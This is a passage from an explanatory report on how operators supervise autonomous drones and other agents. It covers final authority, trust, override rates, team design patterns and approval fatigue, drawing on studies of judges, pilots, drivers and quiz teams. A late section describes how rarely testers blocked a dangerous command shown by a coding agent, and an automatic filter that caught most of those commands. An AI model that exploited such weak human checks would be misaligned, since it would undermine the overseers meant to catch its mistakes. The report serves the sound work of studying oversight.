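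In OFFSET's last shift, the two commanders divided authority over the town, one taking the west side and the other the east. Adams and colleagues measured workload only for the western commander, who had no overload and said that the arrangement had reduced the workload. The other commander felt that their own workload had increased, because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Towards the end, both were sending vehicles to the east side and had to coordinate aloud. Network failures left them waiting for much of the shift, so the western commander's low workload scores are only weak evidence that a second commander helps.

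A fire service that divides the town between two operators should set the boundary along something few drones need to cross, such as the river. It could also divide the work by type, with one person directing the drones and the other taking phone calls and speaking to the officer.

### Writing down who does what

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines share a job. It sets out who does what, what each side must be able to do, and the known advantages and drawbacks. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) developed patterns for a person supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats.

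They started with two. In "task delegation", the system proposes ranked tasks and the person selects one. In "goal delegation", the person sets goals, and the system chooses tasks and carries them out, leaving the person to intervene afterwards. Two naval experts tried an interface for each in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent. Neither pattern was clearly better throughout, so van Tuijn and colleagues combined them and showed the result to two more experts:

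| Stage | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers and filters information | Looks at detailed data when needed |
| Orient | Proposes an interpretation and gives reasons | Checks or corrects it |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions | Chooses one or creates another |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres, but waits before dangerous or escalatory ones | Approves or blocks those actions |

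The experts' feedback supported different levels of automation for different stages. Four opinions are weak evidence, but the pattern is still useful as a checklist, partly because it includes its own drawbacks, such as operators losing track of who is in control and relying too much on the system's early interpretation.

The pattern also shows why exact wording matters. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe "human-approved execution" for dangerous actions, but in the detailed version the system also acts if a visible countdown runs out. An overloaded operator could therefore allow an escalation by failing to look at the screen. The operator has only a veto, so a navy that wants consent would have to remove the countdown. The pattern does let planners lock critical tasks before a mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution.

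Another of their levels, "play delegation", differs from Miller and Parasuraman's idea in a similar way, because the system picks the play and the person has a limited time to object. A fire service that adopts plays has to decide who calls them.

### A pilot with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft, often called loyal wingmen, is the hub of the team while also doing the demanding work of flying their own aircraft. *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) compares three designs for a team in which an F-35 pilot's wingman flies ahead to locate enemy air defences. With levels of automation, planners decide beforehand who does what. With mixed initiative, either the pilot or the machine can step in when better placed to act. Johnson and colleagues' coactive design builds the team around how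 the pilot and the machine depend on each other.

Stensrud and colleagues expected from theory that fixed levels would work well in simple, stable situations and badly in complex or fast-changing ones, where a planner cannot foresee what to delegate. They then rated the designs using workshops with military officers. As expected, fixed levels got a lower rating for coordination when the situation changed quickly. But when there were many enemy radars and launchers, fixed levels got a high rating, above coactive design, though they required a lot of planning. They conclude that the case largely matched the theory, although this high rating did not fit it. They call the ratings preliminary and suggest combining the designs, for example by using plays to make coactive teamwork more predictable.

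*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of how help with flying affects a pilot's other work. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and used information from a drone. The three conditions were no assistance, a simple autopilot the pilot could switch on, and an AI that proposed to take over the flying, which the pilot could accept or refuse.

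| Condition | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 81% | 13% | 13.4 |
| AI proposes a takeover | 89% | 8% | 12.6 |

The AI condition had the best results, and the pilot kept the right to refuse. But participants flew the three conditions twice in the same order, on essentially the same mission. The AI condition came last in each round, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. The results are also averages from an initial trial, and they don't show whether pilots refused the right proposals.

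The US Air Force is developing wingmen under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Two prototypes first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The Air Force planned to decide on production in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000 wingmen, or two for each of 500 fighters.

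Two wingmen are few compared with OFFSET's 100, but flying takes up most of the pilot's attention. If the pilot can spare a fifth of that attention and each interaction takes 30 seconds, two wingmen must each operate for four and a half minutes between interactions. With four wingmen, that rises to nearly ten minutes, which is a long time for an aircraft near enemy missiles to go without guidance.

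### How much of the scheduling people want to keep

A hub has less to do if the machines draw up the schedule, but people might resent losing that role. Matthew Gombolay and colleagues tested this in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (2015). In their main experiment, 24 people each worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch parts and assemble kits, a small-scale version of factory work. Each participant tried three arrangements:

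- **Manual:** the participant assigned all the tasks.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the participant chose their own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest.
- **Autonomous:** the robot assigned all the tasks, including the participant's.

Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues preferred to give authority to the robot (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected them to be happiest sharing it. The robot was also better at allocating the work, whether it allocated all of it or only part (p < 0.001 for both). People probably valued being in an efficient team more than controlling the schedule.

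A second experiment used all-human teams. Participants valued human teammates more than robots, but having authority over the schedule raised a robot's perceived value more than a human's. Participants also gave themselves a disproportionate share of the work more often when one of their teammates was a robot (p < 0.01). An operator acting as the hub of a search team might likewise handle the difficult buildings personally and leave seven drones waiting.

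The participants gave up control of the schedule, which is much less than giving up final authority. Nobody could get hurt if the robot assigned a kit to the wrong person, and scheduling was a problem a computer could solve well. The result supports letting the drones divide up the streets, but it is weak evidence about descents near people, where the operator has to weigh risks that a schedule leaves out.

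In a later series of experiments, published in 2017, Gombolay and colleagues found that people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. Satisfaction scores may not reflect this loss of awareness. An operator who no longer plans the search needs a display that shows who is going where and why, or they will be slow to notice a plan they should overrule.

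### Sizing the flood team

The fire service can size the team for the worst moment instead of the average one. Suppose a drone can safely hover for 120 seconds while it waits for an operator. If a shared problem makes every drone send a request at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, one operator can serve at most five drones in time. Eight drones need a second operator, who cuts the longest wait to 90 seconds.

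A second operator costs money and will often have little to do, since each would be busy with the drones only 36% of the time. The fire service could also have that person handle the phone calls and the map, provided they can turn to the drones within seconds, which someone on call at home could not do.

The cheaper alternative is to reduce the number of questions that cannot wait. The drones could schedule their own routes, the operator could call plays for whole streets, and a drone with an unanswered question about one building could go on to search the next. If no more than five drones can ever have to hover for an answer at the same time, one operator is enough even in the worst case. The drones can enforce that limit themselves by having a sixth drone wait before starting a descent that might need the operator.

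## Checking whether operators trust the agents too little

An operator whose team is the right size has time to judge the drones' decisions, but may still overrule them too often. Suppose the fire service finds that its operators send drones back to a fifth of the buildings marked as clear, and that most of these second searches find nobody. These figures don't establish that the operators trust the drones too little, or that they have learned to doubt the drones because they can overrule them.

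### Three claims about authority and trust

People who worry about final authority often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that authority lowers trust by making operators think an agent is less reliable when they can overrule it. The second is that authority reveals existing distrust, because operators can act on their doubts. The third is that authority encourages use, because people are more willing to work with an agent they can overrule.

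To tell the claims apart, a researcher would give everyone in a group the same agent and give a randomly chosen half the power to override it.

| Claim | Operators' estimates of the agent's accuracy | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority lowers trust | Lower among those with authority | Even people who trusted the agent at the start begin to overrule it |
| Authority exposes distrust | The same in both halves | Most overrides come from people who doubted the agent beforehand |
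| Authority encourages use | Could be the same in both halves | More people with authority choose to work with the agent |

All three could be true at once. The power to override might persuade sceptics to use the drones, and the sceptics might then overrule them often.

The remedy depends on which explanation is true. If authority lowers trust, the fire service has a reason to restrict that authority where the operators' overrides already fail the break-even condition. If authority only exposes distrust, removing the override button would hide the operators' doubts without changing them. If authority encourages use, removing the button could lead some crews not to use the drones.

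Operators can lose some trust in the agents without trusting them too little. If the drones are right 95% of the time and the override button lowers an operator's estimate of how often they are right from 99% to 95%, the operator's trust has become more accurate.

### Why a high override rate is not enough

One operator can override a drone far more often than another without trusting it less, because they may weigh the possible harms differently. An operator who wants to minimise harm should overrule a mark when the chance that it is wrong exceeds Cw ÷ (Cw + Cm), where Cw is the harm from a wrong override and Cm the harm from a missed one. Suppose two operators both correctly believe that a mark has a 5% chance of being wrong. The first thinks that missing a survivor is 10 times as bad as a needless search, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so this operator leaves the mark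 alone. The second thinks it is 100 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 1%, so this operator sends the drone back.

The override rate can be a poor measure of how well people override. Among the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, the few who improved on the algorithm and the many who did worse overrode it at similar rates, at similar levels of predicted risk and for similar-looking defendants.

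Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. A high override rate is therefore a reason to check whether the overrides were right, but it doesn't show why people made them.

A low override rate can be just as misleading, since busy operators may not act on their doubts. The override log also leaves out anyone who distrusts the drones so much that they never launch them.

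### Costly overrides by merchants and judges

Overrides can do harm. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines gains and losses. The merchants raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The reason may be that a tool that learns from past sales has little data when a product is taking off, while a merchant may have heard from garages what they need. The merchant has less to add when a product has a long sales history. If the same is true of the drones, overrides might help on unfamiliar types of roof and do harm on types the drones have encountered thousands of times. The fire service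 should therefore check the results for each type of roof before restricting the operators everywhere.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' overrides also did harm on average, raising the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants. The judges who did better than the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

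Neither result shows that the merchants or judges trusted the machine too little. Someone can think a tool is excellent and still overrule it because they overrate information that only they have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence after being released before trial. That arrest gave them no information about the next defendant and very little about the algorithm.

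A search operator could react the same way. After a crew finds a family in a building that a drone had marked as clear, the operator may send drones back to the next ten buildings, whatever the first pictures show. The fire service can check for this by comparing override rates in the hour before and the hour after such news. If the rate jumps and the extra searches find nobody, the operators probably need help putting one bad case in proportion, which is a different problem from a settled distrust of drones.

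### People use an algorithm more when they can adjust it

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best evidence that giving people authority over a system encourages them to use it. The study varied how much control people had over a statistical model but kept the model the same.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and offered a bonus for accuracy. They told participants truthfully that a model could make the same predictions but was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most groups had to choose, before seeing any of the model's predictions, whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's predictions if they chose to use them.

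| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

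Giving people some control over the forecasts greatly affected how many of them used the model, but how much control they had made little difference. People didn't use all the control they had. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those limited to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.3.

These results also show why counting overrides can mislead. In the laboratory, people who could not change the model's forecasts never overrode it, but two-thirds of them refused to use it. Among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, three-quarters used the model and changed its forecasts by an average of 4.7 percentiles. A manager reading the log would see more overrides in the second group, even though that group's final forecasts were closer to the model's and more accurate.

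People in these two experiments used the model more but didn't clearly trust it more, since Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in confidence or in estimates of the model's accuracy. The effect also occurred with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people make small adjustments raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People apparently want some control over any forecasts they expect to be wrong sometimes.

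Another experiment, with 818 people, tested what happens after people have used the model and seen the results. In the first round, half of them had to accept its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change the forecasts freely. Everyone then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round. People who had been able to change the forecasts were more satisfied and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. 30% of them chose to use the model without changing anything, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept its forecasts unchanged.

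If authority lowered trust, we would expect the opposite. But the people without control had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not learned how inaccurate their own judgement was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why these people preferred their own judgement.

People with full control forecast less accurately than people with limited control, however. In the second round, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used its forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who changed the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and people who forecast without the model were off by 24.5. Participants had chosen these methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but people randomly offered limited adjustments also did better than people randomly offered unlimited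 ones.

Giving search operators the same kind of limited control would not give them final authority. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles cannot correct one that is wrong by 40. A drone's mark is either "clear" or "not clear", so the nearest equivalent is the version in which people could replace half of the forecasts. An operator with a quota of overrides would lose final authority when it ran out, and might then see a face at a window and be unable to overrule the mark. The fire service could limit control where a small change is useful, for example by letting operators shift the edge of a search area by 50 metres without giving a reason, and leave the power to overrule a mark unrestricted.

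Conditions in the experiments were also very different from those in a flood. The participants were students and online workers who had no reason to think they knew anything the model didn't, and nobody was in danger. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm when people have important information the algorithm lacks.

### Trust in automation that can take authority

If having final authority lowers people's trust in an agent, they might trust it more when they cannot overrule it. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) studied automation that could change its own level of authority and make decisions when time was short. In one part of the study, the automation took safety actions without letting people intervene. People's trust tended to decline if the automation was highly but not perfectly reliable, and did not decline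 if it was completely reliable.

Taking away the power to intervene therefore didn't stop trust from declining when the automation sometimes made mistakes, and no search drone will be perfect. But to attribute the decline to the loss of authority, we would need to show that trust declined less among people who could intervene in equally reliable automation.

Itoh and colleagues also found that trust declined when people disagreed with the automation, even when the automation was right. They modelled trust with a first-order lag, in which trust moves part of the way towards each new experience. Suppose trust is measured from 0 to 100, a failure counts as 0 and a success as 100, and trust moves a tenth of the way each time. If an operator's trust starts at 80, one failure lowers it to 72, and it takes four successes to bring it back above 80.

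If the operator wrongly believes that a drone has missed someone, the disagreement may lower trust much as a real failure would. The operator then becomes more willing to overrule the drone, and further disagreements lower trust again. The fire service can break this cycle by telling the operator what each repeat search found. Otherwise the operator may count each needless search as another mistake by the drone.

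Pilots of the F-16 fighter have years of experience with Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot's approval. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with US Air Force pilots from the first year of a study of the system. It concludes that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved supported their trust, and healthy scepticism limited it.

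*Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that the two groups trusted the system about equally, contrary to the expectation that novices would trust it more. But novices reported a greater potential for complacency.

These pilots had final authority and still trusted Auto GCAS, so having an override doesn't always lead to distrust. But every pilot had the same paddle switch, so we can't tell from the interviews and surveys whether the switch raised or lowered their trust. Auto GCAS is also unusually easy to accept because it rarely interferes with what the pilot wants to do, unlike the machine that blocked drivers' lane changes.

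### Quiz teams that could overrule or mute AI

Most of these studies predate agents that run on large language models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 such agents. For one type of question, the players first agreed on a guess without help. They then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made the final decision.

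The players' first guess was right 42.8% of the time and their final answer 81.7%. Gor and colleagues found that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer on 3.9% of opportunities, and dropped their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer on 1.7%. The first percentage applies to questions the players got wrong at first while at least one AI was right, about 384 in 1,000. The second applies to questions they got right at first, about 428 in 1,000. That implies roughly 15 missed corrections and seven cases of being misled per 1,000 questions.

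The figure for missed corrections is uncertain, because Gor and colleagues also report that players adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would mean they missed 5.6%. By either figure, these players trusted the agents enough to use most of their help.

But accepting advice is easy for someone who has no answer. In about half of all cases, the players had no guess or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. They did much worse when their first guess was wrong and one of the two agents agreed with it, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Distrust of AI is a poor explanation, because the players were siding with one AI against another. A search operator who thinks a house is empty might believe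 the one drone that agrees and ignore the one that has detected a survivor.

In the tournament's other type of question, an AI agent could answer without asking its human teammates, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. The players could not overrule individual answers, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, and the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Taking authority away from the agents was therefore usually sound, and it would be badly wrong to count every muting as under-trust.

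The timing was much less accurate. Gor and colleagues estimate that only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, when the agent may already have lost points for its team. The remaining 18% came too early and missed the best moment by more than the late ones did, almost ten questions on average in a game of 20.

The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. This is consistent with players using the mute button to act on doubts they already had. But Gor and colleagues didn't ask players how much they trusted each agent before giving them the button, and every team had one, so the tournament results don't rule out that having the button made players look harder for mistakes.

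### Estimating trust from what operators do

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, published in October 2025, Williams, Chapman and colleagues present a model that partly succeeds in inferring an operator's trust from the operator's actions. They had 51 people supervise a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Widening the formation sped up the search but made detection less reliable, and participants could change the width at any time. While they worked, participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

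In simplified form, the model updates trust at each step as follows:

**new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G**

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far, so it is positive when the robots are doing better than usual. The researchers fitted A, B and G to people's reports. The model uses one set of these values when performance is positive and another when it is negative, so it can describe people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

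Williams and colleagues sorted the 49 participants into three groups. About 59% (29 people) responded in much the same way to good and bad performance, 33% (16) lost trust faster than they gained it, and 8% (four) did the reverse. For the second group, which the researchers call pessimistic, the fitted value of B is negative, which would mean, oddly, that better performance lowers trust. The fit may reflect a gradual drift in these people's reports more than a reaction to the robots.

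Another equation in the model makes the supervisor's interventions depend on trust, so in principle one could estimate trust from the interventions. Williams and colleagues didn't test this. They reported only predictions of people's trust from the robots' performance. Estimating trust from interventions would work only if trust was the main reason people intervened. For example, a supervisor who widens the formation because the robots are low on fuel may still trust them completely.

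The fire service can simply ask its operators how many of the next 100 marks they expect to be right, and compare their answers with the drones' record. Suppose the drones are right 95% of the time:

| Operator's estimate | Overrides | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | Many, mostly wrong | Under-trust |
| 80 out of 100 | Few | Under-trust, hidden by workload or by rules that discourage overrides |
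| 95 out of 100 | Many, mostly wrong | Fear of missing someone, fear of blame, or too much faith in the operator's own information |

One estimate from one shift could be a fluke, so the fire service should ask several times. It should also ask about different conditions, because an operator may judge the drones accurately in daylight but be much too sceptical of them at night.

### Why operators doubt or overrule a reliable agent

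People don't generally start out distrusting machines. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Experienced search operators may therefore be more likely than new recruits to trust the agents too little, even though they also have more knowledge to justify an override.

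False alarms are a common cause of doubt. Because real hazards are rare, most of a drone's warnings may be false even if its false-alarm rate is low, as with automatic braking. An operator who expects this judges the warnings accurately, but trusts the drone too little if they wrongly conclude that it is also bad at marking buildings.

Doubt about an aid's alarms seems to spread to its silence. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. When the aid often gave false alarms, people responded less well to its alarms and were less willing to rely on its silence. An aid that missed failures appeared to affect only how far people relied on its silence.

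A single visible error can also greatly reduce trust. Earlier work summarised by Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose an algorithm over their own forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance. They were much less likely to choose it after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. In the quiz tournament, one agent was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

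A sharp loss of trust after one error can be reasonable. If an operator has seen a drone get 95 of 100 marks right, one more error should lower the estimate only from 95% to about 94%. But if the operator's expectation of 95% carries only as much weight as four observed marks, one error should lower it to 76%. New operators therefore have good reason to react strongly, and the fire service can help by showing them many more marks before the first flood.

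Blame can change what people do without changing their trust. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright says the results are consistent with the recommendation reducing judges' liability if a decision turned out badly.

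Public attention can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. It seems unlikely that the judges' trust in the algorithm rose and fell within a few weeks.

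In both cases, blame pushed judges towards following the machine, but it could push search operators the other way. If an inquiry follows every missed survivor and nobody asks about needless searches, operators can best protect their careers by sending the drone back. Training them to trust the drones wouldn't help. The fire service would have to review both kinds of mistake and judge operators by what they could have known at the time.

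**Wanting to keep a skill** is another reason to overrule a trusted machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people who use AI for tasks they could do themselves may lose both the skill and the motivation to work without it. An operator who never reads a camera picture without help will be a poor judge of when the drone has misread one. Some operators may therefore search a street by hand just to stay in practice, and the log will record this as overrides. The fire service could schedule this practice for quiet periods and log it separately.

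### Remedies that researchers have tested

Limited control has the best experimental support, because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned it at random and it raised both use and accuracy. Its main drawback for a search team is that it doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions about people's lives.

Practice with feedback also looks promising. When two AI agents disagreed in the quiz tournament, the teams chose the correct one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, and the questions changed from round to round, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But feedback is easy to provide, because a fire service can replay old searches and show the operator the correct answer after each decision.

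Explanations are riskier because they can make people more trusting without making them better at judging whether the agent is right. Gor and colleagues found that players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer if an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the features that best predicted which explanation players chose, such as quotations, were not the ones that best predicted whether the agent was right. For a drone, the safest explanation is probably the part of the picture that led to the mark, because the operator can check it directly.

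Confidence scores didn't help much when the quiz agents disagreed. Players who cited the scores as the reason for changing their answer were right only 52% of the time. Each agent produced its scores differently, so a "90% sure" answer from one could be less likely to be right than an "80% sure" answer from another. A fire service that buys drones from two suppliers should test whether their confidence scores are comparable before displaying the scores side by side.

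Just telling people how accurate a machine is has often worked poorly, as the experiment on judging liars showed. An operator can't tell from a drone's overall accuracy whether a particular mark is wrong. It would be more useful to tell the operator that the drones have been right about 98 of the last 100 tiled roofs but only 70 of the last 100 metal ones.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

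Dietvorst and colleagues varied participants' authority over a forecasting model, but the participants weren't supervising an agent as it acted. Gor and colleagues and Williams and colleagues studied more realistic teams, but gave all their participants the same powers. An experiment on whether final authority makes operators trust their agents too little would have to vary that authority within a realistic team.

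It could use a recorded search of 200 buildings in which the drones mark 190 correctly, and run as follows:

1. Train everyone on the same 50 earlier marks, then ask how many of the next 100 they expect to be right. Pay them for accurate estimates.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. One group can only watch, another can reverse up to ten marks, and the third can reverse any mark.
3. After each mark, ask everyone to record privately whether they think it should stand. The answer takes effect only for people with the power to reverse it.
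4. Show everyone the truth about the same buildings at the same time.
5. Ask for new estimates halfway through and at the end.
6. Finally, let everyone choose whether to search a second town with the drones, under the same rules as before, or with the camera pictures alone.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. In a real search, an operator may find out whether a mark was wrong only by sending a drone back. Operators with authority would then see different evidence about the drones than operators without it, and a difference in trust might come from the evidence instead of the authority.

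If the people with authority gave lower estimates than those who could only watch, authority would have lowered trust, but it would have caused under-trust only if their estimates also fell below the true 95%. If the estimates and private judgements were the same in all three groups, the override would merely have let people act on doubts they already had. If more people with authority chose to use the drones in the second town, authority would have encouraged use.

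If people's estimates typically vary by 15 points around the average, the experiment would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Researchers should repeat it with drones that are right 80% and 99% of the time, because Itoh and colleagues' results suggest that people may react quite differently to a machine once they know it can fail. They should also repeat it with trained operators, who are harder to recruit but will have to decide whether to send the drone back.

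## Testing whether operators can and do intervene

When an operator fails to override a drone's mistake, the failure is easy to overlook because the log looks the same whether the accepted mark was right or wrong. Overriding too often is easier to notice because it leads to needless searches. In several experiments, people with full authority over a machine watched it make a mistake and did not intervene.

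### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and operators who seldom do the task by hand lose the skill they need to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job is harder than their old daily work. Operators of a highly automated system therefore need more training than their predecessors did.

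Bainbridge also described a problem that training can't fix. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person watching it has no good way to tell, in the moment, whether a particular decision is wrong.

### Drivers who watched the car crash

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports Volvo's track tests in Sweden of drivers' readiness to intervene. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a car as it followed another vehicle. A safety driver in the back seat maintained the illusion that the car was driving itself. After the car had driven for 30 minutes without fault, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds away. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

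Every driver could have steered or braked at any time, and the instructions had said that objects in the lane would require them to intervene. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time each driver's reactions. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering, and some never put a hand on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

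Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but this doesn't clearly show that over-trust caused the crashes. The researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had a reason to say they were counting on the car. Expectations don't fully explain the crashes either, since 74% of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would.

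Supervising automation also seems to slow down the people who do respond. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than those driving manually.

Many of the Volvo drivers had their eyes on the road when they crashed, so a camera that checked only their gaze would have rated them as ready. For the same reason, the fire service can't establish that its operators will intervene just by checking that they are at their screens.

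### Errors that people miss without time pressure

The Volvo drivers had only seconds to respond, but people also miss errors when they can take as long as they like. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

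| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Typing error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, but people had to understand them to catch the third kind of error. Participants averaged 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so the time an operator spends looking is a poor sign of how well they check.

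One of the correct figures looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of people accepted it.

Beck and colleagues also made overriding more laborious for half the participants, who had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged an error. This group flagged fewer figures, missing more of the AI's errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people demand stronger evidence before overriding, without making them better or worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. A fire service that makes operators type a reason for every override should expect fewer overrides, both justified and mistaken.

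Two other changes had no meaningful effect: a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, and starting with three wrong figures in a row, which might have made people more wary.

People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors. But suspicion helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so it would be a mistake to recruit sceptics for the search team on this evidence. If the drones are right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could lead operators to override them wrongly far more often than it stops operators from missing an error.

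### Approving what a software agent does

Software agents have made this kind of supervision part of ordinary office work. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for the user's consent before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

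To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it had no effect. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

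An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In the published counts, the testers stopped six of the 116 commands the filter let through, or about 5%, so they would have added little as a second check.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the filter its default, and the comparison leaves out how often the filter blocks harmless commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. Low stakes may explain why they caught so few commands overall, but they explain the decline during a session less well, since the stakes stayed the same.

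Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something to judge and a reason to read it.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users let Claude Code run without asking for approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. Blockchain News reports that full automatic approval rises from about 20% of new users' sessions to more than 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. These users have largely moved from approving actions beforehand to interrupting them, but the counts don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

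### When a better display makes people overconfident

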